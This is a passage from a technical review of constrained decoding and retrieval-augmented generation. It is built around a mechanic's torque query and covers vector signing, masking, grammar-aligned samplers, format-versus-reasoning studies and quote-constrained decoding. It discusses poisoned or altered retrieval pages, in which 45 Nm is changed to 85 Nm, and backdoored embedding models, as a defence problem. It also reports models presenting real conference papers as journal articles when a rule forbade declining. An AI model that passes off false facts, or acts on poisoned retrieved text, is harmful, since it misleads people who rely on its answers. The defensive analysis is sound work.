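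The technical studies give more specific instructions for the audits that OWASP recommends. Wanger recommends that the embedding service sign each vector immediately. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend measuring the margins before choosing any tolerance, and preferably replacing the publisher's vectors with recomputed ones. They also recommend signing the embedding settings, such as the model version and the length at which the model cuts off texts, because a verifier that uses different settings will get different vectors from the same page. Neither signing nor recomputing vectors protects against the backdoored embedding models described earlier, since both rely on the model's own output.

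### False text with a valid signature and the right vector

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried to detect false facts in updates by comparing new text with the existing pages, using a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On copies of a page in which a single fact had changed, its AUC was 0.18, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model classified nearly identical sentences as consistent, so it would probably miss a change from 45 Nm to 85 Nm.

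A simpler signal, which flagged new pages that were near-copies of old ones, scored 0.998. An attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole page. A legitimate torque revision from 45 to 50 Nm would also trigger it, so a person would still have to decide which value was right.

Rules about who may change a page worked better. In the researchers' system, one authorised key can add a page, but replacing or deleting one requires signatures from several editors. Together with checks on the order and history of updates, these rules blocked all 12 attacks on the update procedure. A dishonest contributor with a valid key could still add a page that gave 85 Nm, and the system would then depend on text filters or on voting among several sources. If several editors overlook the same typing error, they will sign it, and the page will have a valid signature and a vector that matches its text.

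## How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding acts while the system is choosing tokens, so unlike the checks on the vector store, it affects what the model writes once it has the right page. It can guarantee the form of the mechanic's answer, but it also changes the relative likelihood of different answers, and this can make errors harder to notice.

### Masking one token at a time

Suppose the mechanic's tablet needs the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read, such as {"torque": "40.5 Nm"}. To write each token, the system goes through five steps:

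1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. A checker adds each token in turn to the text so far and tests whether the result could still grow into a permitted output.
3. The system gives every token that fails the test a probability of zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws one of the remaining tokens and returns to step 1.

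Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, call the checker a completion engine and its list of yes-or-no results a token mask. Many researchers simply call the procedure masking. If C is the set of tokens that pass the test, a token y in C gets the new probability

p_C(y) = p(y) / (sum of p(v) over all v in C)

where every probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. For example, after the opening {"torque": " the model might give "40" a probability of 0.5, "about" 0.3 and "54" 0.2. If the field may contain only a number and a unit, "about" drops out. The sum of the rest is 0.7, so "40" rises to 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and "54" to 0.29.

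The method does not change the model's parameters, but it needs the probability of every token at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled out online services such as OpenAI's, which did not give customers those probabilities. But providers can do the masking themselves, and *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenAI API among the products that now do.

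### From a rule to a checker

The simplest way to state a rule is a regular expression, a compact pattern for text. The pattern [0-9]+(\.[0-9])? Nm stands for one or more digits, then optionally a point and one more digit, then a space and "Nm". Software turns it into a finite automaton, a set of numbered states with rules for moving between them:

| State | Example of the text so far | What may come next |
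|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | a digit |
| 2 | 40 | a digit, a point or a space |
| 3 | 40. | a digit |
| 4 | 40.5 | a space |
| 5 | 40.5 and a space | N |
| 6 | 40.5 N | m |
| 7 | 40.5 Nm | the end |

The checker tests a token by running the token's characters through the automaton from the current state. In state 3, the token "5" leads to state 4 and passes, while "Nm" fails at its first letter.

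Maninger and colleagues wrote software that translates the published specifications of web services into regular expressions. When these expressions constrained decoding, models writing code to call the services could no longer produce an address, method or argument that the specification did not contain.

An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep track of arbitrarily deep nested brackets. Program code and mathematical formulas therefore need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. One rule might define an expression as either a number or two expressions joined by a plus sign inside brackets. The checker is then a parser, which tracks the open brackets and rejects any token that would make it impossible to complete the text under the grammar.

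A JSON schema lists the fields that an object must have and the type of each. Dang and colleagues convert schemas into automata by building small automata for numbers and text, then combining them into larger ones for lists and objects. For a set of rules on database queries, their automaton needed 7,999 states when it could be in several at once and 57,263 when it could be in only one.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

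A parser reads symbols of the grammar, such as a number or a unit, but a language model's tokens have different boundaries. A single token, such as "5 N", may contain the end of a number, a space and the start of a unit. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building constrained decoding systems.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operators, bvand, bvlshr and bvor. If the model has written "b" and "v" as separate tokens, the parser's state has not changed, because it has not received a complete operator. A second component, the lexer, tracks the individual characters and determines that "a", "l" or "o" may come next but "x" may not.

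A checker that accepted only tokens ending where a symbol ends would forbid the token "5 N" and make the model produce the same text from tokens it would not normally use. According to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), such misalignment can significantly lower accuracy. To interfere as little as possible, the paper's system, DOMINO, accepts tokens that cross symbol boundaries.

### Speed and unfinished answers

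A vocabulary can have more than 128,000 tokens, and testing each one against the grammar at every step would be slow. The XGrammar engine does most of this testing in advance. For each state of the grammar, it lists the tokens that always pass, those that always fail, and the few whose result depends on earlier text. During generation, it tests only the last group.

This preparation takes time, which becomes a problem when each request comes with a new schema. For example, an agent may choose among hundreds of tools, each with its own format for arguments. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reuse the lists for parts that two grammars share and compile the rest only when the model reaches them. They report compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines, with almost no delay to the answer. On one high-end graphics processor, Dang and colleagues measured 1.83 milliseconds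 per token with masking and 1.69 without it, an increase of 8%. Engines also differ in which schemas they can handle, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) provides 10,000 real schemas for comparing engines.

Ordinary masking does not guarantee a complete output. The checker only tests whether the text could eventually be completed, so a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues limited function calls, or instructions to run software, to 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, 95.3% to 99.2% of outputs were valid, depending on the format and how many candidates the system kept. All outputs were valid when the checker also blocked tokens that would make it impossible to finish within the limit. Generation then took 10% longer than with no constraint.

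### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) sorts constraints by what they restrict. Format constraints fix the shape of the output, validity constraints limit which answers are allowed, and reasoning constraints restrict the steps that lead to the answer.

| Constraint | With the bolt | A wrong answer that still passes |
|---|---|---|
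| Format | A JSON object with a "torque" field | "Tighten firmly" in the torque field |
| Validity | The field must hold a number followed by "Nm" | 54 Nm |
| Reasoning | The model must quote the torque rule and the lubrication rule before it gives a torque | Both rules, correctly quoted, and then 35 Nm |

In the experiments, the format constraint allowed any text in the answer field. The validity constraints used facts about the task, for example, that answers in a certain mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One reasoning constraint made the model begin with "Let's think step by step". Output that obeys such constraints is not necessarily more accurate.

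The reasoning constraint in the table requires more than a fixed opening phrase. A schema can require two fields for quotations and place them before the torque field. The quotations must come first because the model writes from left to right, so a rule quoted after the torque could not influence it. A schema alone can only ensure that the fields contain text, so the checker must also have the retrieved page to ensure that the quotations are genuine.

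If someone has changed 45 to 85 on that page, the model can quote both rules exactly, answer 76.5 Nm and still satisfy all three constraints. The constraints also can't detect that the search returned the wrong bolt's page, unless one of them specifies which bolt the quotation must name.

A badly chosen rule can introduce errors. If the torque field accepts only whole numbers, the model cannot write 40.5. If it accepts only a number with a unit, the model will give the mechanic a figure even when the page gives no torque. The schema therefore needs to permit an answer such as "not found".

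### A worked example of the distortion

Masking is based on whether a token can lead to a permitted output, not on how likely the model is to produce one after that token. For example, a rule might permit only a number followed by "Nm". The model's first token is A with probability 0.9, which begins the wrong answer, 54 Nm, or B with probability 0.1, which begins the right answer, 40.5 Nm.

After A, the model gives only a 0.1 probability to the permitted ending. The other 0.9 goes to forbidden continuations, such as "54, although the page does not say so". After B, the model always continues in the permitted way. Without any constraint, the possible results are:

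- wrong but well-formed: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- wrong and malformed: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- right: 0.1 × 1 = 10%

With masking, both first tokens pass the check because each can lead to a permitted output, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. At the second step, the checker removes the forbidden continuations after A and rescales the permitted one from 0.1 to 1, so the system gives the wrong answer 90% of the time.

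Without the constraint, the model is slightly more likely to produce a B-answer than an A-answer. A-answers have a probability of 0.09 and B-answers 0.10, so excluding malformed outputs, A-answers make up 0.09/0.19 = 47% of permitted outputs and B-answers 53%.

| | Right | Wrong but well-formed | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| The model's own proportions among permitted outputs | 53% | 47% | 0% |

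Masking leaves accuracy at 10% and turns every malformed answer into a well-formed wrong one. The tablet then displays a torque every time, whereas without masking it would reject 81% of the answers and someone would soon investigate. An engineer who monitored only formatting errors would see them fall from 81% to zero and might conclude that the system had improved.

The example's numbers are invented, but Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that permitted only 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model often began with 0, and the mask then forced it to complete the string as 00000, which it would almost never have produced without the grammar.

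### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues define grammar-aligned decoding as sampling only permitted outputs, each in proportion to its probability under the model. *AdapTrack* (2025) expresses the same goal as a ratio. If one permitted output is twice as likely as another under the model, the constrained system should produce it twice as often.

To achieve this token by token, the system needs to know the chance that the model, continuing freely from a given point, would end with a permitted output. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality, c. The correct probability of a token y is then

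q(y) = p(y) c(y) / (sum of p(v) c(v) over all tokens v)

where c(y) is the value after adding y to the text. In the worked example c(A) = 0.1 and c(B) = 1, so A gets 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10) = 47%, as it should. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1.

Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, and there are far too many. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its own outputs instead. It begins with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. If it draws A and the mask removes 90% of the probability after A, it lowers c(A) from 1 to 0.1 and uses the new value for the next output. The first output is still distorted, so a mechanic who asks only once gets no benefit.

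Real tasks need many more samples than this example. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems and measured how far the outputs' average probability was from its target. ASAp came closer than masking in two groups of programming problems but not in a small group of sentence-parsing problems. On some problems, ASAp had barely converged after 2,000 samples.

### Exact and approximate samplers

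Rejection sampling is a simple way to get the right proportions. The model writes freely, and the system discards every malformed output and tries again. In the worked example, 19% of outputs are permitted, so this takes 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3 attempts on average. Stricter rules can make it impractical. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model wrote database test files without constraints, only 2 of 500 outputs had the prescribed form.

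*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that reduces the waste without losing exactness. CARS also lets the model write freely, but after each attempt it rules out every forbidden branch along the path the model took. In the worked example, a single rejected A-answer rules out all malformed outputs, so the system never needs more than two attempts.

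In a test of 1,034 questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translated 57.8% into correct database queries with CARS and 52.5% with masking. CARS needed 1.11 attempts per question, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection. CARS works less well when few of the forbidden outputs begin the same way, because each failure then rules out very little. On one task, which involved writing database test files, it could not produce 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts.

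Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked output and revise it. In the simplest version of their method, each step generates a second masked output and decides whether to switch to it. Each output has a weight, which is the model's own probability for it divided by its probability under masking. The system switches with probability

min(1, new weight / old weight)

In the worked example, the A-answer's weight is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 and the B-answer's is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The system therefore accepts every proposed switch from A to B but only 10% of those from B to A. Ten steps reduce the share of A-answers from 90% to 53%, close to the correct 47%, but require generating eleven outputs to get one. In tests, ten steps reduced the measured distance from the model's own distribution by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1, depending on the version. Unlike rejection sampling, the method always has a permitted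 output to return.

### Looking ahead at lower cost

Other methods estimate c before the user asks anything. Dang and colleagues train a small statistical model to imitate the language model and use it to predict how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. The system writes several candidates in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and copies the better ones. With eight candidates, it answered 69.1% of database questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when masking guided the same procedure. With one candidate, it answered 56.2% correctly, compared with 59.8% for masking. Each token took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as in unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the small model.

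Özgü and colleagues' correction, SHIM, requires much less computation. For each grammar, they have the language model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. While the language model writes, the system multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

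On 14 programming grammars, SHIM's distributions were on average four to five times closer to the target than masking's. The fastest version that used all three inputs took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. It was probably faster than masking because it avoided some needlessly long outputs. On a full database grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output, while SHIM took three to four seconds. This test covered only four queries, and on one of them masking was closer to the target.

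*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion to reduce computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs, so that it can learn to avoid beginnings that the mask would force into bad outputs.

### When the model prefers the wrong answer

All the samplers designed to match the model's own proportions are based on the assumption that those proportions are worth preserving. If A were the right answer in the worked example, masking would be right 90% of the time and an exact sampler only 47%. Park and colleagues found that either ASAp or masking can do better, depending on the problem. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in 12. On another, where masking happened to favour the most likely output, ASAp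 was correct 69 times and masking 363.

For the mechanic, correcting the distortion helps if the model has interpreted the page correctly and masking makes a worse answer more likely. If the model has misinterpreted the lubrication rule and assigns a high probability to 35 Nm, an exact sampler will still usually return 35 Nm.

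## Whether constrained decoding improves reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues argue that well-chosen constraints make answers both well-formed and more accurate, and that some also improve reasoning. But Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that restricting a model's output format makes it reason worse.

Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that change several things at once. An engineer who wants JSON can ask for it in the prompt, enforce it by masking invalid tokens, and choose a schema with or without a field for reasoning steps. Each choice can affect accuracy separately.

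### The dispute of 2024

Tam and colleagues used three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects that people swap. They compared free-form answers with JSON requested in the prompt, JSON from the providers' "JSON mode", and free-form answers that a model converted to the required format afterwards. Stricter methods generally scored lower on these tasks. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

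Some of the damage came from the order of the output. On the letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. One of the steepest drops occurred without masking. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields instead of just asking for JSON. A program could not read about 60% of its JSON answers on that test, which probably explains much of the fall.

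In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the free-form and JSON prompts were very different. One JSON prompt for the letter task told the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt wrote better prompts and ran Llama 3 8B with and without masking. Masking raised its score from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on letters and from 41% to 44% on objects. The letter test has 150 questions, so the gain there was six questions.

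The prompt affected scores at least as much as masking did. On the letter task, a JSON prompt without masking scored 73%, and a plain-text prompt with masking scored 68%. These two conditions differ in both prompt and masking, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of masking.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's results for Llama but got a different result with GPT-4o-mini. On the object task, with three worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 92.7% in free form and 65.9% with an enforced JSON schema. Without the examples, it scored 95.1% and 89.8%. This comparison does not separate the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it. But with the same examples, the model scored only 69.5% when it produced JSON through function calling, a looser method, so the format may have caused most of the drop.

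### Room to compute

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more, the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A grammar that permits only the final answer prevents the model from writing those intermediate results.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, turn this observation into a proof. One of their examples is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a route from point s to point t. The grammar permits only 0 or 1, so the model has to answer with a single token. The argument has three steps:

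1. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce anything that a model with a fixed number of layers computes for one token. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on.
2. If circuits of this kind could solve the route problem for networks of every size, two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, would be equal. Complexity theorists widely believe that they are not.
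3. A suitable model that can write t tokens of working can carry out t steps of any algorithm, including one that finds routes.

If the two classes differ, no such model can solve the route problem under the answer-only grammar, but some model can under a grammar that leaves room for working. The proof applies when the set of permitted answers is finite. The third step shows only that a capable model exists, so a particular trained model may still fail to find the route.

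The theorem also does not rule out a model answering the mechanic in one go, because circuits of this kind can multiply two numbers. But the last step is easier for a model that first writes "10% of 45 is 4.5".

To remedy this, Banerjee and colleagues extend the grammar G to a reasoning part R followed by G. Their system, CRANE, prompts the model to put formulas between the markers << and >>. The model writes freely until it produces the first marker, CRANE masks tokens until the second, and then the model writes freely again.

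The CRANE paper tested nine open models on word problems that use variables instead of numbers, so the answer is a formula. In one problem about the cost of hiring a vehicle, the answer-only grammar produced a valid but wrong formula, free reasoning produced a formula with a syntax error, and CRANE produced the correct formula. Across the nine models, CRANE scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher than free reasoning and 3 to 18 points higher than the answer-only grammar.

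The same experiment shows that the answer-only grammar scored lower than CRANE because the models did not write out their reasoning, not because of masking. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, masking changed the models' scores by between −1 and +5 points, which was less than the gap to CRANE.

### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy under three conditions:

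1. The masked and unmasked systems receive the same prompt x, and it asks for the format that the mask enforces.
2. Both have already written the same reasoning R, so only the final answer remains.
3. The constraint permits the right answer, Y*.

Without masking, the expected accuracy is the probability that the model writes Y* after x and R, or P(Y*) for short. Masking divides the probability of each token in Y* by Zₜ, the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at that step. Over all T tokens of the answer, this gives

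accuracy with masking = P(Y*) / Z*, where Z* = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

Each Zₜ is greater than 0 and at most 1, so Z* is too, and P(Y*)/Z* is at least P(Y*). Accuracy rises if the mask removes any token that the model might have chosen on the way to the right answer, and otherwise stays the same.

In the earlier example of a single masking step, the tokens "40", "about" and "54" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose they always lead to the answers "40.5 Nm", "about 40.5 Nm" and "54 Nm", respectively. The mask removes "about", so Z* is 0.7 and accuracy rises from 50% to 71%.

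This calculation counts "about 40.5 Nm" as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues score answers this way because a program that expects one format cannot use an answer in another. The mechanic would have accepted that answer. By her standard, the model was right 80% of the time before masking and 71% afterwards, because "54 Nm" received part of the probability that the mask removed. Whether the mask helps or harms therefore depends on how one scores malformed answers.

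Many more wrong answers can also reach the user without contradicting the theorem. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, the mask removed nothing along the path to the right answer, so Z* was 1. Accuracy stayed the same, but well-formed wrong answers became ten times as common.

### When the premises fail

The second premise excludes constraints that shape the reasoning, for which Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint forbids every correct combination of reasoning and answer, and is 100% if it permits only correct combinations. A practical constraint permits some correct and some incorrect combinations, and the theorem cannot be used to predict its effect.

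For example, suppose that without a constraint, a model uses both torque rules 80% of the time and calculates correctly in 90% of those cases. The other 20% of the time, it omits the lubrication rule and is always wrong. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A constraint that makes it quote both rules prevents the omission, but the required layout may make the calculation harder. The constraint improves accuracy if the model then calculates correctly 80% of the time, but reduces it if the model does so only 60% of the time.

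The third premise fails when a rule forbids the right answer, for example when the answer is 40.5 and the rule allows only whole numbers. Forbidding only the usual wording of an answer can also lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words but allowed alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

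Rules that a model cannot truthfully satisfy may also lead it to invent things. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) studied such a rule, stated in the prompt rather than enforced by a mask. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list journal articles on computer-science topics where most of the important papers appeared at conferences. They had to fill in every field and could not decline.

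With reasoning off or at its minimum, 75% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66% of Gemini's broke the rule, often by citing a real conference paper accurately. With more reasoning, those shares fell to 13% and 26%. But the share of real papers that the models falsely presented as journal articles rose from 5% to 11% for GPT-5.2 and from 7% to 13% for Gemini. A torque field that does not permit "not found" could similarly push a model to enter a false value.

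### Gains and losses on eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues used ten open models to solve the tasks and an eleventh only to convert free-form answers to the required format. In the main letter test, the models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON. Constraining the format of that JSON changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models and raised it by 12.9 points for the other, Qwen3.5 2B.

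Adding a validity constraint that required exactly four letters in the answer raised accuracy by a further 1.0 to 17.4 points. Llama 3 8B gained the most, rising from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, the model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa". In another, the constraint removed the spaces from "h e n e". In both cases the reasoning was already right, and the constraint corrected only the final answer.

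Such a constraint is most useful when we can infer much of the answer's form from the question. We can infer less from the mechanic's question. If an engineer knows that every bolt in the manual takes between 20 and 60 Nm, a rule limiting answers to that range would block 76.5 Nm, the answer based on the altered page. The model would then have to write another number, but both 35 and 54 are within the range.

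A reasoning constraint that fixed the opening as "Let's think step by step" changed seven models' GSM8K scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, three of four models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The competition has 30 problems, so 6.6 points is about two problems per run. The scores also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the drop is weak evidence of harm, and the smaller gains are no better established.

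### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It compares free-form answers, answers to a prompt that asks for a format, and answers to the same prompt with a mask that enforces the format. The tests covered six open models, four formats and three sets of mathematics, science and logic questions, for 72 combinations.

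The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of these combinations, and in 36 of them the effect appeared with the request alone. Masking had a significant effect of its own in 15, including three where the request had none. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

The models probably lost accuracy because they wrote less. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers went from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' argument about giving models room to work through a problem, even though these formats had a reasoning field.

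Three of the four closed models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not score lower on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a remark that it would proceed to solve the problem. It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only that format.

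In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) also separated the effect of requesting an output format from that of enforcing it, using 200 GSM8K questions, and found that enforcing the format usually hurt performance more than requesting it.

| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

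Asking for JSON helped two of the models. Enforcing it with constrained decoding then lowered scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, although the 4.4-point drop is less reliable because gpt-oss-20b's results varied more.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Compared with only asking for JSON, a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three, SmolLM2, did better with the schema because it followed the request for JSON so poorly.

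In Ray's most striking result, constrained decoding cut the share of Qwen2.5 1.5B's calendar entries with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%, although all the entries were valid with or without it. Asked for a 30-minute meeting, for instance, the constrained model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

### Why the results conflict

Two studies tested Qwen3 8B on GSM8K with its thinking mode off. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the model scored 56.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 90.9% when a mask enforced it. In Verma's study, the scores were 95.1% and 93.9%, respectively. Enforcement therefore appears to raise the score by 34 points in one study and lower it by 1 point in the other, mainly because the scores without enforcement differ so much.

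Nguyen and colleagues required answers to match the format in the prompt exactly. An answer failed if the model wrapped its JSON in code fences, or solved the problem in plain text and added JSON at the end. Only 62.6% of Qwen3 8B's unmasked JSON answers and 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's passed. Enforcing the format raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0% to 86.7%. Lee and colleagues instead tried to recover the answer from badly formatted output, so their unmasked models got credit for answers that Nguyen and colleagues would have rejected.

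The arithmetic behind the no-harm theorem helps sort the remaining results because it also applies to an entire output, including the reasoning. Masking divides the probability of every permitted output by a number no greater than 1, so it cannot make correct, permitted outputs less likely. If accuracy falls while the prompt and settings stay the same, the scorer must have been accepting correct outputs that the mask forbids.

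Most of the loss in Ray's main test fits this explanation. The share of answers that were right fell by 8.7 points, but the share that were both right and in a valid object fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Nearly all the lost answers were ones a program could not have used anyway.

Llama 3.1's 25-point loss in Verma's test could have a similar cause. If the model tended to work through the problem in plain text before writing the JSON, a mask that required JSON from the first character would have prevented it from doing so. Verma's scores alone cannot confirm this.

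The calendar result is harder to explain. At least 91.5% of the unmasked entries were both correct and valid, and exact masking with the same prompt and settings should have preserved that share. The engine may have forbidden outputs that the validator accepted, for example by fixing the order of the fields, or some other setting may have differed. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different engine enforced the same schema, so the choice of engine can affect accuracy. The calendar test is weak evidence against masking in general until someone repeats it with the engine's exact grammar as the validator, but it is good evidence that engineers should test the specific model, schema and engine they plan to use together.

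Mistakes in the setup can also look like an effect of the output format. In Verma's first run, Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% in free form because its thinking mode was on and it ran out of tokens before answering. Verma noticed because the model normally scores about 92%.

### Reasoning first and constraining the answer

If formatting interferes with reasoning, the model can reason first and format afterwards. In the simplest method, the model answers in free form, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. Compared with answering directly in that format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations Lee and colleagues tested and worsened it in two. It also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

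Turning on a model's thinking mode has a similar effect, because the model reasons before it starts the formatted answer. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, most of them on logic puzzles.

In the earlier paper *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a single pass. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask applies from there on. In the later experiments, the trigger was the token that normally ends a model's answer, so the system let the model finish and then made it add a JSON object, which took fewer than 15 extra tokens. Lee and colleagues describe a related method by Reddy and colleagues, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the constrained output with the draft in its context.

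The benefit depends on the model. On the letter task, with format and validity constraints in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher reasoning inside the JSON field (79.6%) than reasoning freely first (76.4%). In a small test by Ray on four small models, formatting the answer after the reasoning gave 40.7% correct, compared with 36.5% for a schema with a field for a short explanation and 26.8% for an answer-only schema.

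With this approach, a model can write "45 × 0.9 = 40.5" as unconstrained text before it fills in the torque field. If it writes "45 − 10 = 35" instead, the field will almost certainly contain 35, which the constraint will accept because it is a valid torque. Because the constraint applies only after the model has written its reasoning, it can't disrupt that reasoning or correct it.

### Mathematics and letter puzzles

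Most of these tests use mathematics, letter puzzles or logic, and none involves retrieval. The model does not have to find the relevant sentence among ten pages, notice that a page concerns a different bolt, or decline to answer when the torque is missing. Most of the models are small and open, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The few closed models are mainly their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

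Function calling is a little closer to the mechanic's case, because the model has to copy details from a request into the right fields. In Verma's test, a schema raised Qwen3 8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced only valid calls, and the schema did not change their accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues also had three models translate 203 short passages into formal logic, so that a program could check whether a conclusion followed. Of all the studies, this test comes closest to working from a supplied page. Llama 3.1 8B got 32.0% right in free form, 39.4% with a grammar that left room for comments, and 46.3% with CRANE. Masking helped here because the program could run only 57% of the free-form translations.

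## Tying the answer to the retrieved text

A JSON schema accepts 54 Nm as well as the manual's 40.5 Nm, because the schema doesn't depend on the manual. Some decoding methods use the retrieved text to constrain the model's choice of tokens. A hard constraint gives unsupported tokens a probability of zero, so the model cannot produce them. A soft constraint only lowers their probability, so the model is less likely to write 54 but still can.

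### Quotations that have to match the page

Aircraft mechanics have to follow approved manuals exactly, and even a sensible paraphrase may break the rules. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed Constrained Hybrid Decoding for such settings. Some of the team work at Airbus Protect. In their system, the model mixes its own words with quotations in square brackets:

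1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket.
2. Inside the brackets, it can write only tokens that keep the quotation identical to a continuous stretch of some retrieved passage.
3. When it produces a closing bracket, it writes freely again.

If v₁ … vₙ is the quotation so far, the permitted next tokens are

F = {v : v₁ … vₙ v occurs without a break in some retrieved passage}

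The system uses a suffix tree, an index of every point in the retrieved text where a quotation could start, to look up F, the set of tokens that can continue the current quotation. It then masks every token except those in F and the closing bracket. If the quotation reaches the end of a passage and F is empty, the system closes the bracket itself. The model cannot end its answer in the middle of a quotation.

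Suppose the bolt's page reads "tighten to a torque of 45 Nm, and use 10% less if lubricated", and it is the only page in the prompt. Once the model has written "[a torque of", it can continue with 45 or close the bracket, but it cannot write 54.

### Results for quotations

Signé and colleagues compared this with free quoting, in which the prompt tells the model to put evidence in brackets but nothing enforces accuracy. In one of their examples, a passage described a test for air traffic controllers as open to "anyone irrespective of experience". A model that quoted freely put "anyone in the general public" in brackets, a phrase the passage does not contain.

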